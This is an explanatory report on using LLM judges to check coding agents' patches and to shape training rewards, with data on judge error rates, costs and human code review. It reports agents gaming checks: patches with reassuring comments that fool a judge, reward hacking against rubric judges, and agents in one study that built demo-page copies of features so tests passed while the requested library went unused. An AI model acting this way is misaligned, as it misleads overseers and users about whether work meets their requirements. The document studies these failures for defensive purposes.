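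| A block is unneeded if, without it, | Precision of the audit | Recall of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| the task's tests still pass | 78.5% | 28.8% |
| the tests still pass, and no behaviour shared with the developers' patch is lost | 65.7% | 35.5% |
| the tests still pass, and the program's behaviour doesn't change at all | 16.4% | 28.7% |

The audit's decisions are the same in all three rows. Under the last standard, most of its removals count as mistakes because they changed the program's behavior, even when they undid something nobody had requested. The standards in the last two rows also depend partly on the model-written probes.

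### How many flags are right?

Even with known error rates, a judge's flags can be mostly right on one set of patches and mostly wrong on another. Suppose a judge flags 80% of violations (its sensitivity) and passes 80% of acceptable patches (its specificity). For every 100 patches, it would give these results:

| | 40 patches violate a norm | 10 patches violate a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 32 | 8 |
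| Violations missed | 8 | 2 |
| Acceptable patches flagged | 12 | 18 |
| Acceptable patches passed | 48 | 72 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32/44 = 73% | 8/26 = 31% |
| Share of passes that are right | 48/56 = 86% | 72/74 = 97% |

In general, if a share $v$ of patches violates the norm, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times v}{\text{sensitivity} \times v + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - v)}.$$

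The first column is roughly the situation in SWE-Shield. The second could be a team whose agent mostly follows the rules. The judge is no worse there, but more than two thirds of its flags are false alarms, and developers who keep finding nothing wrong will stop reading the flags. So a judge has to improve as agents improve to remain useful. This judge would have to pass 97% of acceptable patches to keep 73% of its flags right when only 10% of patches violate a norm.

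The self-audit nearly reaches that level, keeping 96% of the needed blocks, but it does so by flagging very little. If its error rates held and 10% of cases were violations, about half of its flags would be right and it would miss almost two thirds of the violations.

Judge errors also distort measured violation rates. With 80% sensitivity and specificity, the measured rate is $0.2 + 0.6v$, where $v$ is the true rate, so an agent that never broke a rule would have a measured rate of 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of 37% would mean a true rate of 29%. When Yu and colleagues gave that agent the constraints and asked it to revise its patches, the measured rate fell to 31%. That would mean a true rate of 18%, so the constraints would have helped more than the published figures suggest. These corrections assume that the judge errs equally in both directions, which the 80.8% agreement rate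 can't confirm. If the judge mostly misses violations, the true rates are higher than the measured ones.

SWE-Shield adds to the problem by failing the whole issue for one violation. If the panel wrongly flags 10% of the constraints that a patch follows, and its errors are independent, a faultless patch with three applicable constraints has a 27% chance of failing. A judge that checks a patch against many rules therefore needs a very low false-alarm rate on each one.

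### Does the verdict rest on the code?

A judge might also rely on a shortcut, such as favouring short patches or confident comments. It could then agree with people on ordinary patches but misjudge unusual ones.

The self-audit offers some evidence that models respond to what the code does. The auditors removed 40.5% of the blocks that added behaviour the developers had not chosen, but only 14.7% of the untested blocks that matched the developers' behaviour and 2.6% of the blocks needed to pass the tests. They saw neither the tests nor the developers' patch, so they must have told these blocks apart some other way. However, they may have relied on memory, since the tasks come from public projects and Goel and colleagues note that the tasks may have been in the models' training data.

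A model's stated reasons aren't proof either. In another part of Lu and colleagues' system, a model lists the software that a task requires and must quote its evidence word for word from the recorded session. A script then searches the session for each quotation. For the finished tasks, 362 proposals passed this check and 42 failed, so about one in ten relied on evidence that wasn't in the session. A code judge could likewise be required to quote the lines that break a rule and the lines of the repository that establish it. The script would catch invented quotations, but not real ones that fail to support the verdict.

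A stronger test would give the judge two patches that differ only in whether they meet the constraint. Django's merged version of `lock()` and the version from the bug report are nearly such a pair, and a judge that passes both, or flags both, isn't applying the constraint. SWE-Gate's paired sample repairs would also work, since tests already confirm which one meets the constraint. Running a judge on those pairs would measure its misses and false alarms without human labelling. Adding a comment or renaming a variable in both patches would show whether irrelevant details affect its verdicts.

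### What a verdict costs

The compute a judge needs depends mainly on how much it reads. Lu and colleagues recorded 943 calls to their quality judge while building the benchmark. These calls used 112.2 million input tokens and 3.6 million output tokens, or about 119,000 in and 3,800 out per call. The input is far longer than a typical patch and rubric, so it probably includes much of the surrounding code.

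Scoring one patch three times therefore takes about 357,000 input tokens and 11,500 output tokens. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Terra used 0.86 to 1.11 million input tokens and 6,800 to 10,400 output tokens to attempt a task. Judging a patch this way therefore takes roughly a third as many input tokens as writing one, but more output tokens.

At illustrative rates of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, scoring a patch three times would cost about 41 cents, or $410 for a thousand patches. The actual cost could be lower, because 65% of the judge's input repeated text that the provider had already processed and stored, and providers usually charge less for that.

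SWE-Shield's panel makes about eleven calls per patch, because three models separately judge an average of 3.6 constraints per issue. Each prompt contains only the issue, one constraint and the patch. Adding callers of the changed code and neighbouring files would let the models apply broader rules, but they would have to process that extra text in every call.

The delay depends mostly on the length of the judge's output. A model that writes 50 tokens per second would need about 76 seconds for 3,800 tokens. Separate calls can run at the same time, so a panel takes about as long as its slowest member. The hour that Lu and colleagues allow for judging a patch is a limit, not a typical time. A minute or two is short compared with the four or five minutes Terra typically took to attempt a task, and it would rarely hold up a pull request. But waiting that long after every edit would be a nuisance,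 when a linter can respond almost at once.

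## What happens when the judge's verdict is used to train the agent?

A judge's verdicts, including its mistakes, can shape an agent's behaviour in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example patches token by token, and the judge's verdicts determine which examples it sees. Trainers can drop patches that break a norm or clean them up first. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores several attempts at each task, and its scores become part of the reward. Goel and colleagues found that agents write most of their unneeded code during the fix itself, and they recommend training as one remedy for over-editing.

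In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a judge to help produce fine-tuning data. The agent proposes several next steps, the judge picks one using a rubric with four criteria, and the process repeats until the agent finishes. The whole attempt becomes a training example only if the final patch passes the tests. Fine-tuning on 500 such attempts gave better test results than fine-tuning on attempts selected by tests alone. The criteria cover the agent's working habits, such as running tests and avoiding loops, but not whether the patch suits the project.

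In reinforcement learning, a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares attempts at the same task. If attempt $i$ has reward $R_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the training signal for that attempt is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

In practice, $\sigma$ includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. If the reward depends only on the tests and every attempt passes, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Such a reward therefore can't teach an agent to prefer a narrow catch to a broad one that also passes, but a norm verdict can.

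### Combining the verdict with the test result

Suppose a judge scores each patch from 0 to 1 for how well it follows the project's norms. One option is to use the tests as a gate, so that the judge's score counts only if the patch passes. Another is a weighted sum, here 0.4 for passing plus 0.6 times the judge's score:

| Patch | Tests | Judge's score | Reward with gate | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
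| Narrow fix | pass | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Sprawling fix | pass | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Tidy patch that doesn't work | fail | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 |

The gate ranks the sprawling fix above the broken patch, but the weighted sum reverses that order. Giving the tests more weight than the judge would prevent the reversal, because the judge's score could then never make up for a failed test.

Leaving tests out of the reward altogether is worse. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, describes a study in which rewarding a model for quality alone led it to produce empty code or comments, which avoid faults such as broad exception catches.

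*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a judge's score to the test result but limits its size so that every passing attempt outranks every failing one. The model being trained acts as the judge, comparing pairs of its own attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 34.7% of tasks after this training and 32.1% after training on tests alone. The judge's rubric for passing attempts favours targeted fixes without unnecessary changes, but in the main experiments the judge compared only failed attempts. That rubric therefore had no effect on the reward, and the gain is not evidence about scope norms.

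Limiting the judge's term preserves the ranking of attempts, but doesn't necessarily limit how strongly the judge affects training. Suppose four attempts all pass the tests and the judge takes 0.02 off one of them, making the rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0.98. Under GRPO, the last attempt gets an advantage of $A = -1.73$. It would get the same advantage if it had failed the tests and received 0, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. A variant that only subtracts the average of the other attempts' rewards would give $-0.02$ for the objection and $-1$ for the failure. Dividing can therefore make a trivial objection count as much as a broken patch whenever all the attempts get the same test result.

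### Training for smaller edits

The best-measured training of this kind uses no judge. It penalises the size of the edit, which a script can calculate.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put small bugs into working Python functions, so that the smallest fix is known in advance. They measure the distance $d$ between two versions of a function as the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to get from one to the other, divided by the length of the longer version. The excess edit is

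$$e = d(\text{patch}, \text{buggy code}) - d(\text{reference fix}, \text{buggy code}).$$

A repair that passes the tests scores $0.1 - e$, where $e$ is its excess, and one that fails scores $-0.2$. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scores below one that fails, as in the weighted sum. With a plain request to fix the bug, GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting averaged an excess of 0.299, and a working repair with that excess would score about the same as a failed one.

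Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 4,141 buggy programs in four ways. They then tested it on kinds of bug that it had not seen in training, and on LiveCodeBench, a general programming benchmark:

| Training method | Repairs that passed | Excess edit | Change on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the reference fixes | 45.8% | -0.008 | -14.9 points |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own smallest working repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | -6.9 points |
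| Learning to prefer its smallest working repair to its largest | 78.7% | 0.092 | -4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

The model fine-tuned on the reference fixes had a pass rate of 93.2% on familiar kinds of bug, so it had mostly learned to undo particular corruptions. Reinforcement learning generalized better. On real Java bugs from the Defects4J collection, it cut the 4B model's excess edit from 0.114 to 0.060, while the pass rate fell from 7.4% to 7.0%.

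Prompting achieves part of this without training. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 across 50 combinations of model and setting, and raised the pass rate by 2.3 points.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, changed the fine-tuning objective instead. They align each buggy program with its fixed version and give double weight to the tokens that the two share:

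$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_t w_t \,\ell_t}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if the token also appears in the matching buggy code,} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\ell_t$ is the model's error in predicting token $t$. One Defects4J bug needs only `break` changed to `continue`. The untrained model rewrote the surrounding logic and failed the tests. After ordinary fine-tuning it fixed the bug but added a check for empty values, and after PAFT it changed the one word.

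The training set has 1,535 pairs of buggy and fixed programs. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B fixed 6.1% of Defects4J bugs at the first attempt after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.1% after PAFT, and its average edit fell from 93.5 characters to 80.7. PAFT also trains on the prompt and orders the examples from small changes to large ones. With those two parts held fixed, the double weighting raised the fix rate from 8.3% to 10.1% and cut the average edit from 111.2 characters to 80.7. Quadruple weighting gave a fix rate of 8.2% and an average edit of 106.9 characters. The edit averages cover only the bugs that each version fixed, so they compare slightly different sets of bugs.

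Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, had a model insert bugs into correct programs, which produced 10,242 training examples in Python and 11,200 in Verilog, a language for designing hardware. A correct repair earns 1 minus a small penalty for editing more than the other correct repairs in its group, and an incorrect one earns 0. The penalty applies only when enough of the group is correct. The training reward doesn't use a reference patch, though the evaluation does. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, where a "precise" repair is correct and changes no more lines than the reference fix:

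| | Python, correct | Python, precise | Verilog, correct | Verilog, precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward with edit penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

The middle row matters most for anyone who trains on tests alone, because the model fixed more bugs but its fixes became much less precise. The near-perfect precision in Verilog in the last row may overstate how well the method works, since the test programs come from the same dataset as the training programs and a model inserted the bugs in both. The Python test bugs are more independent because people wrote them.

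Applying the penalty to every group gave almost the same Python results (90.7% correct and 81.7% precise) as using the accuracy condition, which Ke and colleagues present as a safeguard. The effect therefore seems to come from the penalty itself. The penalty never exceeds 0.05 in the best setting, but it probably had such a large effect because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group.

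### What closeness to a reference teaches

These methods teach models to avoid unnecessary changes, including some to error handling and defaults. Zhu and colleagues had a model label 530 repairs from five leading models that worked but were heavily over-edited. It labeled 64.2% as adding broad validation, checks or fallbacks, and 34.7% as changing outputs or side effects. A model trained to avoid unnecessary changes should do both less often, even without any information about the project.

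The agent won't learn why the project's developers chose one design over another. In Django's `lock()`, for example, the merged version catches `BlockingIOError` and the broad version catches `OSError`. Neither word is in the old function, so both versions are the same distance from it. If both pass the tests, both earn Zhu and colleagues' full reward. PAFT would train on the word `BlockingIOError`, but at the ordinary weight, since the double weight goes to copied tokens. It would show the model which exception the developers named in that function, but not why they named it.

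The download timeout is a worse case. Changing the default from 30 to 60 replaces one token, while the fix the user wanted, `fetch(url, timeout=60)` in the import job, adds four. If the reference patch is the fix the user wanted and both changes pass the tests, changing the default has a negative excess and gets a higher reward than the reference.

The reference may also be only one of several good answers, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Zhu and colleagues audited 100 heavily over-edited repairs and found unnecessary edits in 82.3% of the cases they could decide. The rest of those cases were valid alternative fixes, which the reward would still have penalised.

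All three methods train on small programs or single functions, where the bug is local by design. Zhu and colleagues found that rewarding only small edits, with no credit for passing tests, still produced a 77.5% pass rate. That works because someone made each bug by changing a token or two, so staying close to the buggy code is nearly the same as fixing it. This isn't true of tasks that need a new helper or a change across several files, where a strong penalty on edit size could teach an agent to patch the symptom.

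### Rewards from rubrics

A rubric can express norms that an edit distance can't. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, have one agent explore the repository and write criteria for the task, and a second model apply them to each patch. The criteria fall under four headings:

- **File change:** the edits are minimal, local and sufficient.
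- **Specification:** the patch does what the issue asks.
- **Integrity:** it doesn't weaken tests, rename things wholesale or refactor broadly.
- **Runtime:** it should behave as intended when it runs.

The judge gives each criterion a verdict $s_i$ of 0 or 1 without running the code. Each criterion has a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 3, and the patch's score is $\sum w_i s_i / \sum w_i$.

Raghavendra and colleagues used the scores to choose one of 16 patches for each SWE-bench Verified issue. When Qwen3-32B wrote the patches, the chosen ones solved 40.6% of issues. Choosing at random solved 22.6%, and using a model that predicted correctness without a rubric solved 37.1%. A perfect choice would have solved 51.4%. "Solved" here means that the patch passed the tests, and the experiment didn't train the agent.

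Patches that pass the tests but get a low rubric score matter most for a norm reward. GPT-5 classified the criteria these patches failed and judged 54% of them useful, such as those that showed a patch had missed the root cause. The other 46% were redundant, too prescriptive or in conflict with the issue or the tests. Developers' own patches scored well overall but lost marks under file change, where the rubrics sometimes required the edit to be in a particular place. An agent trained on these scores would learn to satisfy the flawed criteria as well as the useful ones.

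Selection can also work on single steps. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* that accuracy on command-line tasks rose by 5 to 10% when a stronger model picked each action from four or eight candidates. They too measured task success and did not train any models.

It is not yet known whether a design judge can train an agent whose patches maintainers prefer. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no well-documented study that used a maintainability model as the reward in reinforcement learning and then measured maintainability independently. Some related studies graded the trained model with the same judge that had labelled its training data, and in one of them the improvement was smaller when a different judge did the grading.

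### The judge's mistakes under selection

A judge that is right about most patches can still be wrong about most winners. Suppose 2% of an agent's passing patches contain something that fools the judge, such as a confident comment explaining that a broad catch is deliberate, and that the judge scores these above every honest patch. If the trainers keep the highest-scoring of $n$ attempts, the chance that the winner is one of them is $1 - 0.98^n$:

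| Attempts compared | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner fools the judge | 2% | 8% | 28% | 73% |

The judge is no worse in the last column. Comparing more attempts gives its rare mistakes more chances to come first.

A judge that only passes or fails patches avoids this particular problem, since a fooled pass ranks no higher than an honest one. Repeated training brings it back more slowly. Suppose an agent writes three kinds of patch that pass the tests. At the start, 60% use a narrow catch, which the judge passes 80% of the time. Another 38% use a plain broad catch, which it passes 20% of the time, and 2% use a broad catch with a reassuring comment, which it passes 95% of the time. In each round, the agent learns to produce the three kinds in the proportions in which they passed:

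| Round | Patches the judge passes | Patches with a broad catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 40% |
| 5 | 81% | 7% |
| 10 | 82% | 16% |
| 20 | 88% | 51% |
| 30 | 93% | 85% |

For the first few rounds, training works as intended. Random errors do little harm here, because the judge still passes narrow catches much more often than plain broad ones. Eventually the systematic error determines what the agent learns, though the judge's pass rate rises throughout. Real training usually limits how far a model can move from its starting point and may stop well before round 20, so the table illustrates the mechanism but is not a forecast.

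Experiments outside coding have found this kind of divergence. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models against one judge and evaluated them with three strong judges from other model families. A stronger training judge reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it. Where the rubric left out important kinds of failure, judges using it preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. A code rubric that ignores unrelated extra work, as Lu and colleagues' does, also leaves out a kind of failure.

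### When the agent can see what counts

An agent can neglect what a check doesn't cover, even when the check is error-free and there is no training. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a data table from one web framework, React, as a reusable library for another, Angular. They scored the result with 222 tests of its behaviour, which need something on screen and so run on a demo page that is supposed to use the library.

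The researchers ran GitHub's Copilot CLI 18 times, with Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. In six runs the agent had no access to the tests. It built a real library every time but passed only 148 to 189 tests. In the other 12 runs it could run the tests and see which ones failed, but it couldn't see the tests' code. Eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222 tests, and the twelfth, in which the agent never ran the tests, passed 161.

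In seven of the 12 runs, however, the demo page contained its own copy of at least one main feature, such as sorting or column resizing, and the library's version was unused or missing. One run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. To confirm that unused library code did nothing, the researchers replaced it with empty functions. In one GPT run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, while the same change to a properly connected library made 12 of them fail.

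The instructions asked for reusable components in every run, and in half of the 12 runs they also described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". With that warning, Claude kept its library in use in all three runs and GPT did so in one of three. Without it, Claude did so in one of three and GPT in none. These numbers are too small for a firm comparison of the models. But the agents dropped a requirement the user had written down, so an unwritten expectation seems at least as easy to lose. Claude's runs lost some unwritten expectations too. All three libraries it built without access to the tests included a package manifest (the file needed to publish a library) and tests that the agent wrote itself, while none of the six built with access had either.

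A good remedy would be to keep the tests and also check that the demo uses the library. The researchers' audit did this mechanically, once they had thought of the requirement. Removing the tests would be a poor remedy, since the libraries built without them lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours.

### Keeping the judge honest

Trainers have three main defences against a judge's mistakes: human labels held out of training, more than one judge, and repeated recalibration. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

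Human labels have supported some of these measures before training. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison of 100 pairs of repairs, the excess edit agreed with the majority of three annotators on which patch was easier to review in 94.8% of decided cases. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) tested a judge against human labels before using it to remove training tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests. Neither result shows how a judge performs on patches from an agent that has trained against it. In the three-patch example, the judge misses 24% of broad catches at the start and about 95% by round 20, because the agent has learned to write the kind the judge misses. A miss rate estimated from round 0 labels would still be 24%.

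A second judge can reveal the problem during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one from another family. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one judge is more generous, so the warning sign is a gap that changes as training goes on. Comparing the scores can't detect a mistake that both judges make.

Recalibration remains a proposal for code judges, because none of these studies measured what happens when people repeatedly label a coding agent's latest patches and correct the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions changing the rubric during training as one way to reduce exploitation. The three-patch example suggests that people could notice trouble with few labels. If they read 100 new patches at rounds 5, 10 and 20, they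 would find about 7, 16 and 51 broad catches, while the judge's pass rate kept rising.

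## What does human review catch, and what does it cost?

Researchers measure a judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with people's, so it matters how consistent people are. In an experiment published in March 2026, four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation generator Sphinx, and one maintains pytest.

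### Would a maintainer merge it?

The agents ran on five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: three versions of Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in a private copy of each project as it stood at the time of the issue. Nobody told them whether a person or an agent had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for each refusal, and estimated how close the patch was to one they could merge.

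The set also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. The researchers treated that figure as the best score an agent could expect and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%.

The main analysis covers 265 agent patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The agents' rates below follow from the published averages:

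| | Agents' patches that passed the tests | Merged human patches |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer would merge it | about 37% | 68% |
| The maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way there | about 57% | about 85% |

The maintainers therefore refused about 63% of the patches that had passed. After the adjustment, that share falls to about 45%, which the researchers describe as roughly half.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers sometimes refuse good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accept a share $a$ of good patches and a share $b$ of bad ones, and their overall acceptance rate is $r$, the share of good patches is

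$$q = \frac{r - b}{a - b}.$$

Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers accept no bad patches ($b = 0$), and gives an estimate that about 55% of the agents' passing patches are good. If maintainers accepted 10% of bad patches, the estimate would fall to about 47%.

Some refusals were not about unwritten norms. The maintainers could choose between three main reasons: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Most unwritten norms fall under quality. Opus 4's patches were accepted hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of the patches that fell short did so only on quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

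Human contributors normally respond to review, but the agents had only one attempt and couldn't. The researchers therefore don't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches, and they expect better prompting to solve many of the quality problems. The newest model tested is also a year old. The maintainers saw no linter or test results, though the researchers told them that the patches had passed the tests. But they ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents.

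### Refusing patches that the project had merged

The 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points because it comes from only 47 human patches. Even so, the maintainers rejected about 15 patches that their own projects had accepted, probably after some revision. Many of these rejections seem to have been over finishing touches. If every patch the maintainers accepted was at least 80% of the way to being ready to merge, then about 8 of the 15 they rejected were too.

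Projects change their standards, so a maintainer might now reject code that was normal when a colleague merged it. The lack of automatic checks may have made some reviewers more cautious. Maintainers of the same project may also disagree about its standards.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it didn't have two people review the same patch. The scikit-learn patches were split between that project's two maintainers. If standards had changed and today's maintainers all shared the new ones, two of them would agree on every patch. If each had an independent 68% chance of accepting any of the human patches, they would agree on only

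$$0.68^2 + 0.32^2 = 56\%$$

of them. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

How strict individual reviewers were may also explain some of the differences between projects. After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was below the test pass rate by 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so the pytest result could reflect the project's norms or that reviewer's taste.

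If maintainers often disagree about which patches to accept, one maintainer's refusal is weak evidence that a patch broke a norm the project holds. A judge trained on one person's decisions would learn that person's preferences along with the shared rules. Agreement with people on 80% of patches sounds poor for a judge if people always agree with each other, but it may be close to the best possible result if they don't. Having two maintainers label the same patches and give reasons would show whether a project's maintainers agree.

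### Why projects refuse agents' pull requests

Projects can refuse a pull request for reasons unrelated to its code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 refused pull requests from five coding agents. In 35.7% of cases the agent had clearly failed, based on evidence such as failing tests or a comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were refused for workflow reasons, such as being duplicates or inactive, and 33.1% had no visible reason for refusal.

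These categories can't show how often pull requests violate norms, because a pull request that a maintainer closes over a broad exception catch, without saying so, is counted as unexplained. Sometimes nobody looks at the code. Among the 600 unmerged agent pull requests in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), the largest group closed without meaningful human interaction.

Raskin and colleagues studied a narrower group, pull requests that maintainers had labelled or renamed as "AI slop". They searched 10,000 popular projects and found 1,786 of these in 76 projects, with the monthly number rising from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. These are some of the reasons that maintainers gave, sometimes more than one for the same pull request:

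| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| It broke the project's policy on AI | 141 |
| The changes made no sense | 122 |
| It looked AI-generated | 117 |
| The change added nothing of value | 92 |
| It broke the contribution guidelines | 88 |
| It fixed a fault that never occurs, or added a feature nobody had discussed | 46 |
| The change was too large or too small | 37 |

Only 439 of the pull requests, about a quarter, got no reason, although Raskin and colleagues write that most of them got none. Two projects, Transformers and Click, account for 339 of the 439, so maintainers elsewhere usually did give a reason.

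Maintainers objected to speculative or pointless changes more often than to the amount of code. The median pull request in this group changed 37 lines in two files. Agents seem to submit most of the pull requests that are rejected for their size. In the sample for *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), every pull request that reviewers refused for this reason came from an agent.

These refusals would need a lot of filtering before they could serve as training labels. If the reason given is "it broke the contribution guidelines", someone can check the rule, but "it looked AI-generated" could teach a judge to penalise a writing style. The slop labels also cover only what maintainers noticed and chose to mark, so they can't show how many bad changes got through.

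### What reviewers repair and what they miss

A pull request may be merged partly because a reviewer helped fix it. Peralta and colleagues also inspected 364 merged pull requests and found visible reviewer involvement in 15.4%. In half of these, the agent revised its code after feedback, and in the other half a reviewer added commits. The corrections usually concerned missing tests, the configuration of automatic checks or the project's own conventions, and rarely the core of the change.

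Reviewers were involved in 29 of 49 merged pull requests from GitHub's Copilot but 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. The agents worked in different projects, and some projects have stricter review than others, so this difference doesn't prove that Codex wrote better code.

Another study gives a much higher figure. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of the agents' merged pull requests, all from Claude Code, were merged only after human revision. Peralta and colleagues' sample includes just 8 merged pull requests from Claude Code, too few to test that result. They also counted only feedback and commits from reviewers, so they would miss changes that users made to the agent's code before submitting it.

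Qi and colleagues provide rare evidence on whether reviewers' decisions were right. They studied agent-written changes meant to make software faster, a claim that others can check by running the code. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 delivered less than claimed, and 9 had no significant benefit or made the software slower. Of the 23 rejected changes that the researchers could run, 6 delivered the claimed improvement.

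The maintainers let through at least 9 changes that didn't do what they were meant to do, and may have refused 6 that did. These counts don't give error rates, because Qi and colleagues chose merged changes that edited a test but refused changes that reported a measurement. Maintainers may also have had good reasons to refuse a change that made the code faster, such as the code becoming harder to maintain.

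Fourteen of the 30 merged changes also altered the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Such changes are closely related to the norm of leaving defaults and error handling alone. The result suggests reviewers often overlook them or accept them, but nobody asked the maintainers which they had done.

Reviewers also seem to consider a contributor's record when judging a patch. Projects merged about a third of an agent's performance fixes when the agent had little or no successful history in that project, and 70% when it had a good record. The type of inefficiency, the tests and the reported measurements showed no such link with acceptance. Trusting a contributor with a good record is sensible when time is short, but it may lead a reviewer to read the next patch less carefully.

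### How much time does review take?

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, in which the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on code review. Of the respondents, 71% had shifted their reviews towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 56% spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. Tests and linters can't settle these questions, so automating the simple checks doesn't remove the slowest part of the work. Developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests.

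He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, measured what happened at a company that set out to double its output with AI. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
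|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the share that reviewers commented on fell from 39% to 21%, so the number with comments grew about 1.7 times. The share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, so the number with no human review grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, and approved about twice as many without comment.

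Pull requests marked as AI-written took about 20% longer to finish after the first human review than others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. They didn't need more rounds of revision. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human code. The results may differ because one comes from a single company, where authors and reviewers know each other.

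The queue is clearer among the slowest pull requests. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The figure for all pull requests recovered better, but He and colleagues found this was because more of them bypassed substantive review.

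The company's reverts and follow-up fixes didn't become more common relative to its output. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but neither measure would detect a copied helper function or an exception handler that hides a rare failure. A team usually reverts a change because something has visibly gone wrong, and these faults can stay hidden for years.

This company had unlimited AI budgets and an explicit target, so its experience may be more extreme than most. Still, the pressure is widespread. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 reviewers, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Many made their effort depend on whether the change had a limited scope and a reason grounded in the project, so an over-edited patch may not get a careful reading.

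*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 points lower, though the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. The review rate fell below 30% for people who operated fleets of agents. Their rate had been only about 50% before agents were in use, so part of the difference between them and other people comes from who they are and how they work.

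### Letting a judge choose what people read

A judge can reduce the workload by selecting the patches that need a human reader. The judge in the earlier example is right about 80% of violations and 80% of acceptable patches. If 40 of 100 patches violate a norm, people read the 44 that the judge flags instead of all 100, and 8 violations go through unread.

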